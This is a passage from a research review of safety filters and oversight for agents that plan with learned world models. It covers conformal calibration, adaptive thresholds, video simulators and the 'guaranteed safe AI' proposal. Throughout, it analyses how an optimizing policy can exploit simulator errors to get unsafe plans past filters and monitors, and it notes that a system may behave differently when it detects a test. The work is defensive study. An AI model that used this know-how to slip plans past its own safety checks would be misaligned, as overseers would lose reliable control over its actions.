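| Numbers in the state | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Share of predicted outcomes inside UPSi's ellipsoid | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps with no valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps with no valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Seconds per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.3–1.7 | 10–26 |

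Agents violated constraints less often during training with UPSi than with XMPSC, especially on Cartpole and the drone, and they earned about as much reward as agents with no filter. So refusing uncertain plans didn't stop them from learning these tasks. A high rate of changed actions may also matter less than it seems, because UPSi makes the smallest correction it can and many corrections may be tiny.

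Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that XMPSC did worse because nothing prevents it from exploiting the model, which matters more in larger state spaces. That is plausible, but UPSi also predicts uncertainty differently and finds valid plans more often, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The settings are also far from what the theorem requires. For the drone, the ellipsoid covers only 40 percent of the outcomes that the ensemble predicts. The filter also needs at least 10 seconds to check one action, which is still too slow for flying a real drone.

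### Which assumption would an optimizer have to break?

To get a spill past UNISafe, an optimizer needs a transition that the simulator predicts wrongly but the networks agree on. The statistical guarantee and its assumptions can still hold when this happens, because the guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even for familiar transitions. UNISafe's score stayed low when the simulated car in *When World Models Lie* crossed its slippery patch.

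The same transition would break UPSi's assumption of negligible bias. As long as its assumptions hold, the theorem covers every plan in the certain set, however many plans the planner compares. This is an advantage over a guarantee that holds only for typical data. The designer can also test the assumption by checking whether real outcomes match the average prediction for plans that the filter has accepted. But the assumption has to hold everywhere in the certain set, because a single exception could be enough for a search to find an unsafe plan that the filter accepts.

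An optimizer could also exploit predicted noise. Both certainty measures compare disagreement with expected randomness, so the same disagreement counts for less where the networks predict a lot of noise. In UPSi, more predicted noise also makes the ellipsoids larger and safe plans harder to find, which offsets the effect. UNISafe has no such correction because it judges safety by the expected outcome and doesn't plan for unlucky ones, so disagreement in noisy situations could go undetected.

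In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) address the second half of that problem by searching for the worst plausible outcome of each action. One of their examples is a car that sometimes steers opposite to its command, so a command to turn away from an obstacle may send the car into it. Their search has to exclude unfamiliar latent states because a search for bad outcomes exploits simulator errors too. Otherwise, it might produce a false prediction that a car driving safely past the obstacle will suddenly swerve into it, and the filter would then refuse a harmless action. On a real robot arm, their method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

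The experiments offer only limited evidence on how the two filters respond to optimization, because neither rewarded a policy for getting dangerous actions accepted. LOMPO's policy had been trained to keep disagreement low, and UNISafe still removed more than half of its failures. But the filter overrode 60 percent of that policy's steps, so the policy had not learned to stay below the threshold. UPSi faced a more relevant test, because the agent trained its policy on the same ensemble that the filter used for its plans, so an error in the ensemble could mislead both. But the agent also kept collecting real data and retraining the ensemble, which could correct such errors after they had caused a failure.

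Optimization also affects the guarantee that UNISafe does have, because a new policy produces new kinds of trajectories that the held-out ones don't represent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that every policy update breaks exchangeability in this way, and it widens the safety margin before each update by a bound on how much the update can change the outcomes. For UNISafe, the loss of exchangeability would mainly cause more false alarms and unfinished tasks.

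*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts from a policy whose risk the designer accepts and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action than the accepted policy does. It sets that limit using data from the accepted policy, so the guarantee applies to the policy that the procedure selects. This removes the bias from choosing among many candidates, and the guarantee doesn't depend on whether an ensemble's uncertainty estimates reveal its errors. But the designer needs real outcomes from the accepted policy, not imagined rollouts.

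## Can real observations correct the certificate during operation?

Once a robot is running, every new camera image shows how accurate the simulator's last prediction was. Two safety filters published in 2026 use this feedback to become more cautious when the simulator is wrong. They work best on errors that build up or recur over several steps, but they can't prevent a failure that is itself the first visible sign of an error.

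### A threshold that follows the errors

Both filters use adaptive conformal inference, a method from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). It updates an error threshold after every step, using the errors observed during operation, whereas ordinary conformal prediction sets the threshold once from held-out data.

The method keeps a working error rate α_t and sets the threshold so that a share 1 − α_t of past errors lie within it. A miss is a new error above the threshold, and any other step is a hit. After each step,

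new α_t = old α_t + λ(α − m),

where α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the threshold. A hit raises α_t by 0.01, which narrows it slightly. Four hits cancel one miss, so α_t stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

The long-run miss rate therefore has to approach 20 percent, whatever the data look like. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so the next step is certain to be a hit and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the next step is certain to be a miss. This keeps α_t between −λ and 1 + λ. If α_t starts at α, it follows that over T steps

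|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT).

For the settings above, the limit is 85 percentage points after 20 steps, 17 after 100, and 1.7 after 1,000. The limit at 20 steps is too loose to rule out a miss at every step.

The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the bound holds however the robot's surroundings or its policy change. Gibbs and Candès tried the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. During the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive threshold kept the miss rate for the mortgage company Fannie Mae near the target, while a fixed threshold did not. Gibbs and Candès chose to display four stocks on which the fixed threshold clearly failed, but the adaptive one did well on all 12 they examined.

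An average miss rate is a poor guide to the chance of a miss at any particular step. A threshold that is infinite on four steps out of five and below zero on the fifth has a miss rate of exactly 20 percent, even though it does not depend on the data. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) make this objection to long-run coverage as a standard of validity.

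Holding the average close to its target can make individual steps less reliable. Suppose conditions are stable and the threshold is exactly right, so that each step has an independent 20 percent chance of a miss. Over 10,000 steps, the number of misses then typically differs from 2,000 by about 40. With λ = 0.05, adaptive conformal inference keeps the difference to at most 17, so it has to keep moving the threshold away from the right value. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that any method makes individual steps less reliable if it holds the miss rate over T steps to within less than roughly 1/√T of the target.

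### Checking the value function against its own target

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), which applies this method to the switching threshold of a latent safety filter. During training, the critic's estimate Q for an action moves towards a target R, calculated from the value of the next state with the safety Bellman equation. In operation, the camera shows the real next state one step later, so ACoFi can recompute R from that observation.

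ACoFi tracks the error max{Q − R, 0}, the amount by which the critic overstated safety. It adds the current error threshold to the value that a proposed action must reach, so the filter switches to the fallback policy sooner when the critic has been overstating safety.

Huriot and colleagues give what they call a soft guarantee. In the long run, on at most a fraction α of steps does a task action lead to a state whose learned value is below the chosen minimum. The guarantee concerns the learned value, which can be an inaccurate measure of real safety.

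They tested ACoFi with α = 0.2 on a simulated car whose simulator was trained on data from only one constant speed. In the tests, they randomly changed the speed, the steering or both by up to 100 percent of their normal size. They also tested it on CarGoal, a harder driving task with fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages per run. Each run had about 600 steps for the first car and 1,000 for CarGoal. A low-value step is one on which the learned safety value fell below the required minimum.

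| Task | Low-value steps, no filter | Low-value steps, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, as trained | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Car, random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Car, random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |

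In CarGoal, ACoFi had about a quarter as many low-value steps as the fixed threshold, used the fallback policy no more often, and reached about as many goals (1.20 per run against 1.16). The unfiltered car reached 5.92 goals per run, so both filters greatly reduced task performance. The guarantee doesn't explain ACoFi's advantage, because the fixed threshold's rate of 14 percent was already below the 20 percent target. The table also reports low scores from the value function whose errors ACoFi is meant to correct, rather than collisions.

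That dependence can hide an error completely. In the four-state example of the bag, the false twist that seems to rescue the sweets leads the critic to give lifting the bag a value of 1. After the lift, the camera shows the lifted bag, exactly as predicted. But V(Lifted) is also 1, so

R = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} = 1,

and the gap between Q and R is zero. The gap is zero again when the sweets start to slide. After the twist, the sweets lie on the table, R drops to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} = −0.8, and the gap jumps to 1.8. Every observation along the way was real, but ACoFi interpreted each one with a value function trained in the wrong simulator.

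*When World Models Lie* shows the same problem in its slippery-patch test, where the simulated car moves faster than in training. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch, because the value function rated the car as increasingly safe. The switching threshold didn't adapt, and the car hit the obstacle.

### Measuring the simulator's error directly

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal) compares the simulator's predictions with observations before using the value function. At each step, the simulator predicts the next latent state, and the encoder infers the actual one from the new image. The distance between the two is the prediction error. Adaptive conformal inference computes a radius from the errors so far, and the filter searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value. It accepts the proposed action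 only if this value exceeds the switching threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by at most 0.2 per unit of latent distance, and the switching threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest possible value is 0.4, so the filter accepts the action. If the simulator's errors increase the radius to 2, the lowest possible value is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the fallback policy takes over.

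In the slippery-car case, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car clear of the obstacle. This is a single illustrated run, so it shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

Cao and Bansal then compared failure rates on the simulated arm that places a globe on a shelf next to a vase. They trained the simulator on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. They created mismatches by changing the time that one simulator step represents or by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain latent filter or ACoFi.

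UNISafe failed even less often under the mismatches, but it frequently left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and calling the fallback policy until the arm stalled. The new filter also left more runs unfinished, partly because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

In the tomato-throwing test on a real arm, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When conditions matched the training data, all the filters rescued many failed throws. When the experimenters jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

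UNISafe didn't stall on the real arm, but these replays used fixed actions, as the Jenga test did, so they couldn't test for stalling or for a policy that adapts to the filter. The search for the lowest value took about 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for this arm's 67-millisecond control cycle.

### What the coverage theorem covers

Cao and Bansal cap the radius at q_max because a larger one would include latent states that correspond to no physical situation. For the simulated arm, they set q_max from 100 calibration trajectories, the same way UNISafe sets its threshold.

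The radius in use is the smaller of q_max and the adaptive threshold, so an error exceeds the radius only if it exceeds at least one of them. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, errors exceed the adaptive threshold on at most 20 + 17 = 37 percent of 100 steps. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, there is a 95 percent chance that errors exceed q_max on at most 10 percent of steps. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem's result that, with 95 percent confidence, the error exceeds the radius on at most 47 of 100 steps.

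The same proof gives a tighter bound, because the 17 points allow for deviations in either direction and only an excess of misses matters here. Since α_t starts at 0.2 and can't fall below −0.05, at most five misses can occur beyond the expected 20. The total is then 35 of 100 steps, or 3.5 seconds out of ten at the simulated arm's normal pace. Over very long runs, both bounds approach 30 percent. The real arm used looser settings, for which the theorem allows 62 of 100 steps, with 75 percent confidence.

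This is a statement about prediction error, and it doesn't limit the number of failures. An error beyond the radius is harmless if the arm is far from the vase, but a single one when the arm is close can make it knock the vase over. Even when the real state lies within the radius, the lowest value found there comes from a value function trained in the flawed simulator. With the false twist, Lifted and Sliding both have a value of 1, so searching the states around them lowers the score only if the radius reaches states that the value function already rates as unsafe. Cao and Bansal say their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

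Measuring prediction error in the latent state also requires an encoder that retains information about the hazard. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests this with 600 pairs of scenes from a maze. In each pair, a ball has the same position, speed and planned motion, and only the location of a block differs, which makes the motion dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner's encoder received images that showed the block but produced almost identical latent states for both scenes, and the planner's filter failed to distinguish the scenes in any pair.

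That filter still met its statistical target. It was calibrated to accept 2 percent of all hazards and accepted 1.8 percent, but it accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards caused by the block. A filter with its own encoder, trained on safety labels, accepted 2.9 percent of the block hazards. A monitor that compares predicted and observed latent states is prone to miss the same hazards as the first filter.

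### How a policy search breaks the calibration

The adaptive half of the theorem holds for any policy, including an optimized one, because it makes no assumption about the data. The other half, the limit q_max, depends on exchangeability, which a policy search can break.

If 99 calibration trajectories and one new trajectory are exchangeable, the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest prediction error. But if the calibration trajectories come from a policy that never twists the bag, and a search in the simulator selects a policy that always does, the trajectories are no longer exchangeable. The new trajectory contains a transition that the simulator predicts badly and that no calibration trajectory includes, so it will almost certainly have the largest error. If that error exceeds q_max, the filter can't widen its search far enough to match it.

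A policy can also change how its surroundings behave. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, a simulated car plans a path past a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the car's prediction assumes the pedestrian walks straight on. The designer draws a region around the pedestrian's predicted path that should contain the actual path 90 percent of the time. When the designer calibrated the region only once, at the start, the share of actual paths inside it fell to nearly zero as the car's plan changed. When the designer recalibrated after each change but didn't allow for the next one, the share was also near zero in the early rounds.

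Coverage stayed at its target when the researchers enlarged the region before each update by

β × (largest change in the car's controls),

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to such a change. The designer now has to know β, or estimate it from data. A second test, with one drone flying among five others, showed no loss of safety under any of the methods. The other drones had been trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the first drone's policy did. Broken exchangeability removes the guarantee, but the actual error rate may still be acceptable.

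Repeated learning turns this into a loop, because past data determine the next policy, which determines the next data. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, call this feedback covariate shift. They counter the optimizer's curse by adding a safety margin based on the largest underestimate across all candidate policies, so that it also covers the one the search selects. The method requires a finite list of candidates and a fallback policy already known to be safe, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds.

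The adaptive half of the theorem still holds under a policy search, but it does not restrict which steps can be misses. If 20 percent of steps may be misses, a single miss that coincides with a dangerous action can cause a real failure. A search that rewards task success and does not penalise real failures does nothing to prevent such coincidences, and it may select for them if the dangerous action earns more reward.

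### Errors that come without a warning

Adaptive filters also need time to react. α_t falls from 0.2 to zero, and the radius reaches its maximum, only after five misses in a row. The radius can grow sooner if the recent errors are large enough to change the record of past errors. At 15 decisions per second, five steps take a third of a second, which can be soon enough for a car that enters a slippery patch well before an obstacle.

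With the false twist, real observations come too late to correct the certificate before the sweets spill. The simulator correctly predicts the lift and the first movement of the sweets, so the prediction error stays small and the radius shrinks. Its first wrong prediction is that the twist returns the sweets to the bottom of the bag, and they are already on the table when an observation contradicts it. The filter then becomes more cautious, which may protect the next bag.

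Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* that adaptive conformal inference also makes the same correction after a minor violation as after a severe one. They replace m in the update with m(1 + βc), where c is the severity of the violation and β is a weight that the designer chooses. With β = 10 and a severity of 0.5, a miss lowers α_t by 0.29 instead of 0.04. In their experiments, violations were less frequent and less severe than with the standard method. The larger correction still comes after the violation, and the guarantee still limits only long-run averages.

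Averages are the wrong measure of safety if a single failure is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If that chance is 99.9 percent at every step, an agent has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe. If it is 100 percent on 999 steps and zero on the last, the average is still 99.9 percent, but catastrophe is certain.

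Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour and recovering from mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that when mistakes can be irreparable, any algorithm will in general either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn without catastrophic risk, their algorithm asks less and less often as the time horizon grows, and its added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero.

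The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* asks for help when the current state is far from the relevant states in which it has asked before, so it gets its correction before it acts. Neither adaptive filter can do this. But the method works only if the distance reflects the danger. If a robot measured distance with the maze planner's encoder, a blocked path would look as familiar as a clear one, and the robot wouldn't ask for help.

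## Do larger video world models remove the problem?

Most of the simulators described so far are small networks trained for one robot or task. Newer ones start from video generators with billions of parameters, and policies trained inside them do better on real robots. But these simulators still make errors, many of which show failures as successes, and the gap between simulated and real success can widen as a policy trains.

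### How a robot learns from generated video

An action-conditioned video model takes recent camera images and a short sequence of robot motions, and generates the images that should follow. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built the one in *WoVR* by training Wan2.2, a general video generator with about five billion parameters, on robot recordings. The policy is a vision-language-action model that has already learned to copy demonstrations. During a rollout, it receives generated images in place of camera images and chooses the next motions, which the video model uses to generate the next images.

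A second network supplies the reward. In WoVR, this is a small classifier that takes the generated images as input and outputs success if it estimates the probability of success at 50 percent or more. Jiang and colleagues also tried a larger model that graded progress from 0 to 10. It sped up early training but led to similar final results, and rollouts took about three times as long.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several rollouts from the same starting point and makes the actions in the better-than-average ones more likely. If two of eight rollouts count as successes but one of them would have failed in reality, the update reinforces both equally. The false success could come from the video model, which might show a grasp that wouldn't hold, or from the classifier, which might label a failed grasp a success. GRPO doesn't train a critic, so the value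 errors that complicate the offline benchmarks can't arise here.

### Gains on real robots

Jiang and colleagues trained policies for two robot arms, the Franka Panda and the AgileX Piper, and ran each policy on three real tasks, with 30 trials per task. The Piper has noisier position readings and less stable control than the Panda. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains in a video model but does little to control the model's errors.

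| Robot | Initial policy | After WMPO | After WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO gained 13.4 points on the Franka but only 3.4 on the Piper. The Piper gain is three more successes in 90 trials, which could easily be chance. WoVR gained 28.9 points on the Franka and 13.4 on the Piper.

WoVR has four features meant to limit hallucination, which Jiang and colleagues define as a systematic mismatch between simulated and real outcomes:

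- Every prediction also uses the first image of the episode, which keeps the scene from drifting.
- Training adds noise to the recent images, so that the model learns to cope with flaws in its own output.
- Some rollouts start just before the point where the task usually goes wrong, which leaves fewer generated steps for errors to build up.
- Once the policy has improved, the designer records new runs with it and retrains the video model on them.

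They tested the last two features on LIBERO, a robot benchmark, using its physics engine in place of the real world. With a video model trained on 1,500 recordings of the initial policy, the average success rate on two groups of tasks was 75.8 percent. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised it to 77.5 percent, but adding 1,000 recordings of the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 percent. Starting every rollout from the beginning of the task lowered the 82.5 percent to 79.7 percent.

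The training curves suggest why the new recordings helped. Before the video model was updated with them, success in the simulator could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. Afterwards the two were closer. The policy may have been exploiting the simulator, but a policy that only moved into unfamiliar situations would produce the same pattern, and the reward classifier may account for part of the gap.

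*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the video model fixed and reduced the reward for unrealistic clips. A separate network estimates how far each generated clip departs from reality, as a score H from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies the reward by 1 − αH. The best α was 0.3 on two of the three LIBERO task groups. At that setting, a false success with the worst possible score still receives 70 percent of the reward, while an accurately simulated failure receives none. The average success rate rose from 48.7 to 63.7 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for a version of WoVR that also kept its simulator fixed. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 trials, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

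More accurate physics also helps. *GroundedDream* generates a version of each recorded run from the same first image and actions. A comparison network learns to tell the two versions apart by how the scene changes, and the video model learns to reduce the difference. After this training, the model scored a successful action sequence above a failed one 85 percent of the time in one group of LIBERO tasks, up from 71 percent. On four real tasks with 50 trials each, training in the video model raised the success rate by 8 points without this alignment and by 20 points with it.

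More data alone may not achieve this. *GroundedDream* cites a study in which a hundredfold increase in training video, up to 30,000 hours, brought only limited gains in predicting how objects interact. The paper also lists as a limitation that its aligned model stayed fixed while the policy trained, because an improving policy may reach situations the model has not learned.

All of these studies measure task success, and none certifies safety. The best Franka policy still failed in 18 of 90 trials, and the counts don't distinguish harmless failures, such as dropping a slice of bread, from dangerous ones, such as hitting someone's hand. The studies do show that, on these tasks and with this much training, useful experience in the simulator helped the policies more than its errors hurt them. But that result is an average, and averages can hide rare but dangerous failures.

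### Failures that look like successes

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that released robot world models often predict success for actions that fail in reality. They altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early, and executed the altered actions to see which ones failed. On 484 action sequences that had failed, a model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success about 80 percent of the time. It was no better than chance at scoring successful sequences above failed ones.

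The probable cause is again training data that mostly show successes. In a case from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot had failed to lift a milk carton, but the video model generated a successful lift with no visible flaw. A false rescue of the sweets would be the same kind of error.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the altered runs, including those that had still succeeded. False predictions of success fell to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs. In the main run, the chance that the model scored a success above a failure rose from 50 to 74 percent, but the share of real successes it rejected also rose, from 31 to 38 percent. On a group of longer tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5 percent of the failures but rejected 99 percent of the successes, which shows that a pessimistic simulator can be as uninformative as an optimistic one.

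The type of failure in the data mattered more than the number. With equal numbers of failures, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successes and failures, while failures from the policy's own runs produced a gap of 0.014. Unlike an ordinary failed run, an altered demonstration shows what a different action does from the same starting point.

### Three places where a prediction goes wrong

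Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that world models hallucinate mainly because they lack data on particular situations. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and traced its errors to three stages.

The encoder and decoder can fail on a maze the model has never seen, putting the agent and the goal in the right places but drawing the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model may also ignore the action and predict whatever usually happens next. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error changes. A third failure appears over many steps, when a rollout reaches an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

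They also propose three warning signals, none of which requires labeled errors:

- Decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- Measure how much the prediction moves during the last steps of its own computation.
- Generate the same prediction from several random starting points and measure the spread.

After Hansen and Wang adjusted the signals for motion in the scene, each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality across 9,000 held-out sequences. These sequences came from recordings, so the test doesn't cover behaviour that a search has selected for simulated success. All three signals could also miss the false twist. An image of a full bag on a table is familiar, so it should change little when decoded and encoded again, and the predictions may agree on it. Similarly, rollouts in some smaller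 latent models seem to drift back to well-recorded situations.

The signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang used the first signal to choose actions that the model seemed likely to predict badly, carried them out and trained on the results. This uses optimization to find the simulator's errors so that the designer can correct them. With 50 such recordings for each of ten new tasks, the squared error in reconstructed images fell roughly 75-fold. Rollouts had been far worse than simply repeating the last image, but became better than that baseline.

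The benefit for control was smaller. A planner using the model scored 0.276 out of 1 before the new data and 0.325 afterwards. It scored 0.362 when the recordings came from experts or people playing the tasks. Recordings of random actions made the rollouts almost as accurate, but the planner then scored only 0.228. These differences are uncertain because there were only three test episodes per task, but they illustrate that better predictions on average don't guarantee better decisions.

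Scale did help with the first kind of error. An encoder and decoder from Wan 2.1, trained on far more data, reconstructed images from the ten new tasks about as well as images from familiar tasks. The smaller model needed the extra recordings to do the same. We can't tell from either result whether a larger model predicts the effects of unfamiliar actions correctly. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots.

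### Tracing a failure to particular predictions

When a policy does worse in reality than in the simulator, the largest visual error may not have contributed to the gap. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) describes a method for finding the predictions that did. The method takes one real run that went worse than predicted and rebuilds it many times, using the simulator's prediction at some steps and the recorded outcome at the others. If a rebuilt run leaves the recorded path, the simulator generates the rest.

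Each step then receives a Shapley value, which is the average change in total reward, over the possible combinations of the other steps, when that step switches from the recorded outcome to the simulated one. Suppose the arm lifts the bag, the sweets slide, and the twist spills them. The simulator predicts the lift and the slide correctly, so switching those steps doesn't change the reward. But it predicts that the twist rescues the sweets instead of spilling them, so the twist receives the whole difference in reward.

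A run of T steps has 2^T combinations of steps, too many to try. Li and colleagues therefore divide the run into two blocks, discard any block that makes no difference and keep dividing the rest. This works if only a few steps matter and their effects don't cancel out. In one test, they blacked out the screen at 15 moments in a game of Pong, which lowered the score from 21 to 15. The method traced the loss to two of the blackouts, one of which came 64 steps before the lost point.

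They also tested two learned simulators, whose errors were almost all optimistic. One overestimated the score in Pong by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000. The other, which simulates a robot arm moving a cube, predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that had failed. In one of these, the arm dropped the cube and the simulator then showed it picking the cube up again. Replacing one prediction with the real outcome raised the predicted distance to the goal from 42 to 418, close to the true 424.

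On average, the Pong simulator needed 2.7 corrections before it predicted the real result, compared with 6.0 when Li and colleagues corrected the steps with the largest image errors first. The cube simulator was harder to repair. Only 18 of 45 failures needed corrections to fewer than half of the run, so its errors were not as sparse as the method assumes. A designer can use the method to decide which situations to record next, but it requires a real failure first.

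### Ranking policies is easier than training them

Video models have a better record when used to evaluate policies trained elsewhere. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. They compared eight versions of a policy in the simulator and on the robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates were lower than the real ones but strongly correlated with them.

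The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, based on only a handful of conditions. The simulator also predicted well how policies compared under new backgrounds and distractions, but new objects were harder to assess because every policy did badly with them. The full study included more than 1,600 real trials.

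Those policies had learned from real demonstrations, so they hadn't been selected for doing well in Veo. The same is true of the six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where the correlation with real success was 0.983. That simulator received each policy's action sequence in advance, so its errors couldn't affect what the policy did next.

Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, trained a video model on 30,110 hours of robot recordings and report a correlation of 0.99 with a physics simulator. They conclude that policies can be trained in the model, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that. Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10, 20 and so on up to 80 percent, and a video model predicts every rate exactly. A ninth policy, trained in the model, learns a trick that always works there but never in reality. Including it lowers the correlation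 from 1 to 0.31. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, at least in finite decision processes, any large enough set of policies contains a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, and training searches far more than eight policies.

Even a ranking of ordinary policies can depend on how the designer runs the simulator. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies in five video models. The models trained only to reconstruct images put two of the policies in the wrong order when they were limited to two computation steps per prediction to save time.

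Evaluation in a video model may be most useful for finding failures. The Gemini team searched edited scenes for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. A predicted failure is useful even if the simulator is often wrong, because somebody can check it on the robot. A prediction that there are no failures is much harder to check, since the simulator would have to be right about every dangerous run the policy could produce.

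## What follows for overseeing agents that plan with world models?

An overseer that approves an agent's plans has to rely on predictions that nothing will go wrong. In the usual proposal, the agent submits a plan and the overseer runs it in a world model. The overseer then allows or blocks the plan by comparing the predicted outcome with a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The robot arm's safety filter already does this for single motions, and some researchers want to oversee far more capable agents the same way.

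### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that holds relative to the world model. The paper argues that testing alone can't give this assurance, because testers can miss a failure and a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

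Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. But bridge engineers use mechanics tested on many structures, while a latent simulator is supported only by its training data. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no world model. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.

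Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and they consider a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above, where the verifier can quantify how much of the possible behaviour it hasn't yet covered. A critic trained in imagination can't do this. The latent safety filters are therefore a weak form of the proposal, and their failures don't refute the stronger forms.

The world model also has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If a pedestrian can move up to two metres in the next second, a car's plan has to be safe wherever the pedestrian ends up within that range. The car no longer needs to predict where the pedestrian will go, but it has to leave more room, and someone still has to justify the two-metre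 limit.

An agent can exploit the specification as well as the model. A measurable stand-in for harm may match human judgment in ordinary situations but stop matching it once an agent optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a specification that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing from optimizing further. The agent can still exploit the model, however. If it also earns reward for its task, it keeps searching among the plans that pass the safety check, and some of those pass only because the model is wrong.

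### Objections to guarantees about the real world

One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the worst-case error bound again, and it protects against a search only if ε also holds for the plan the search selects.

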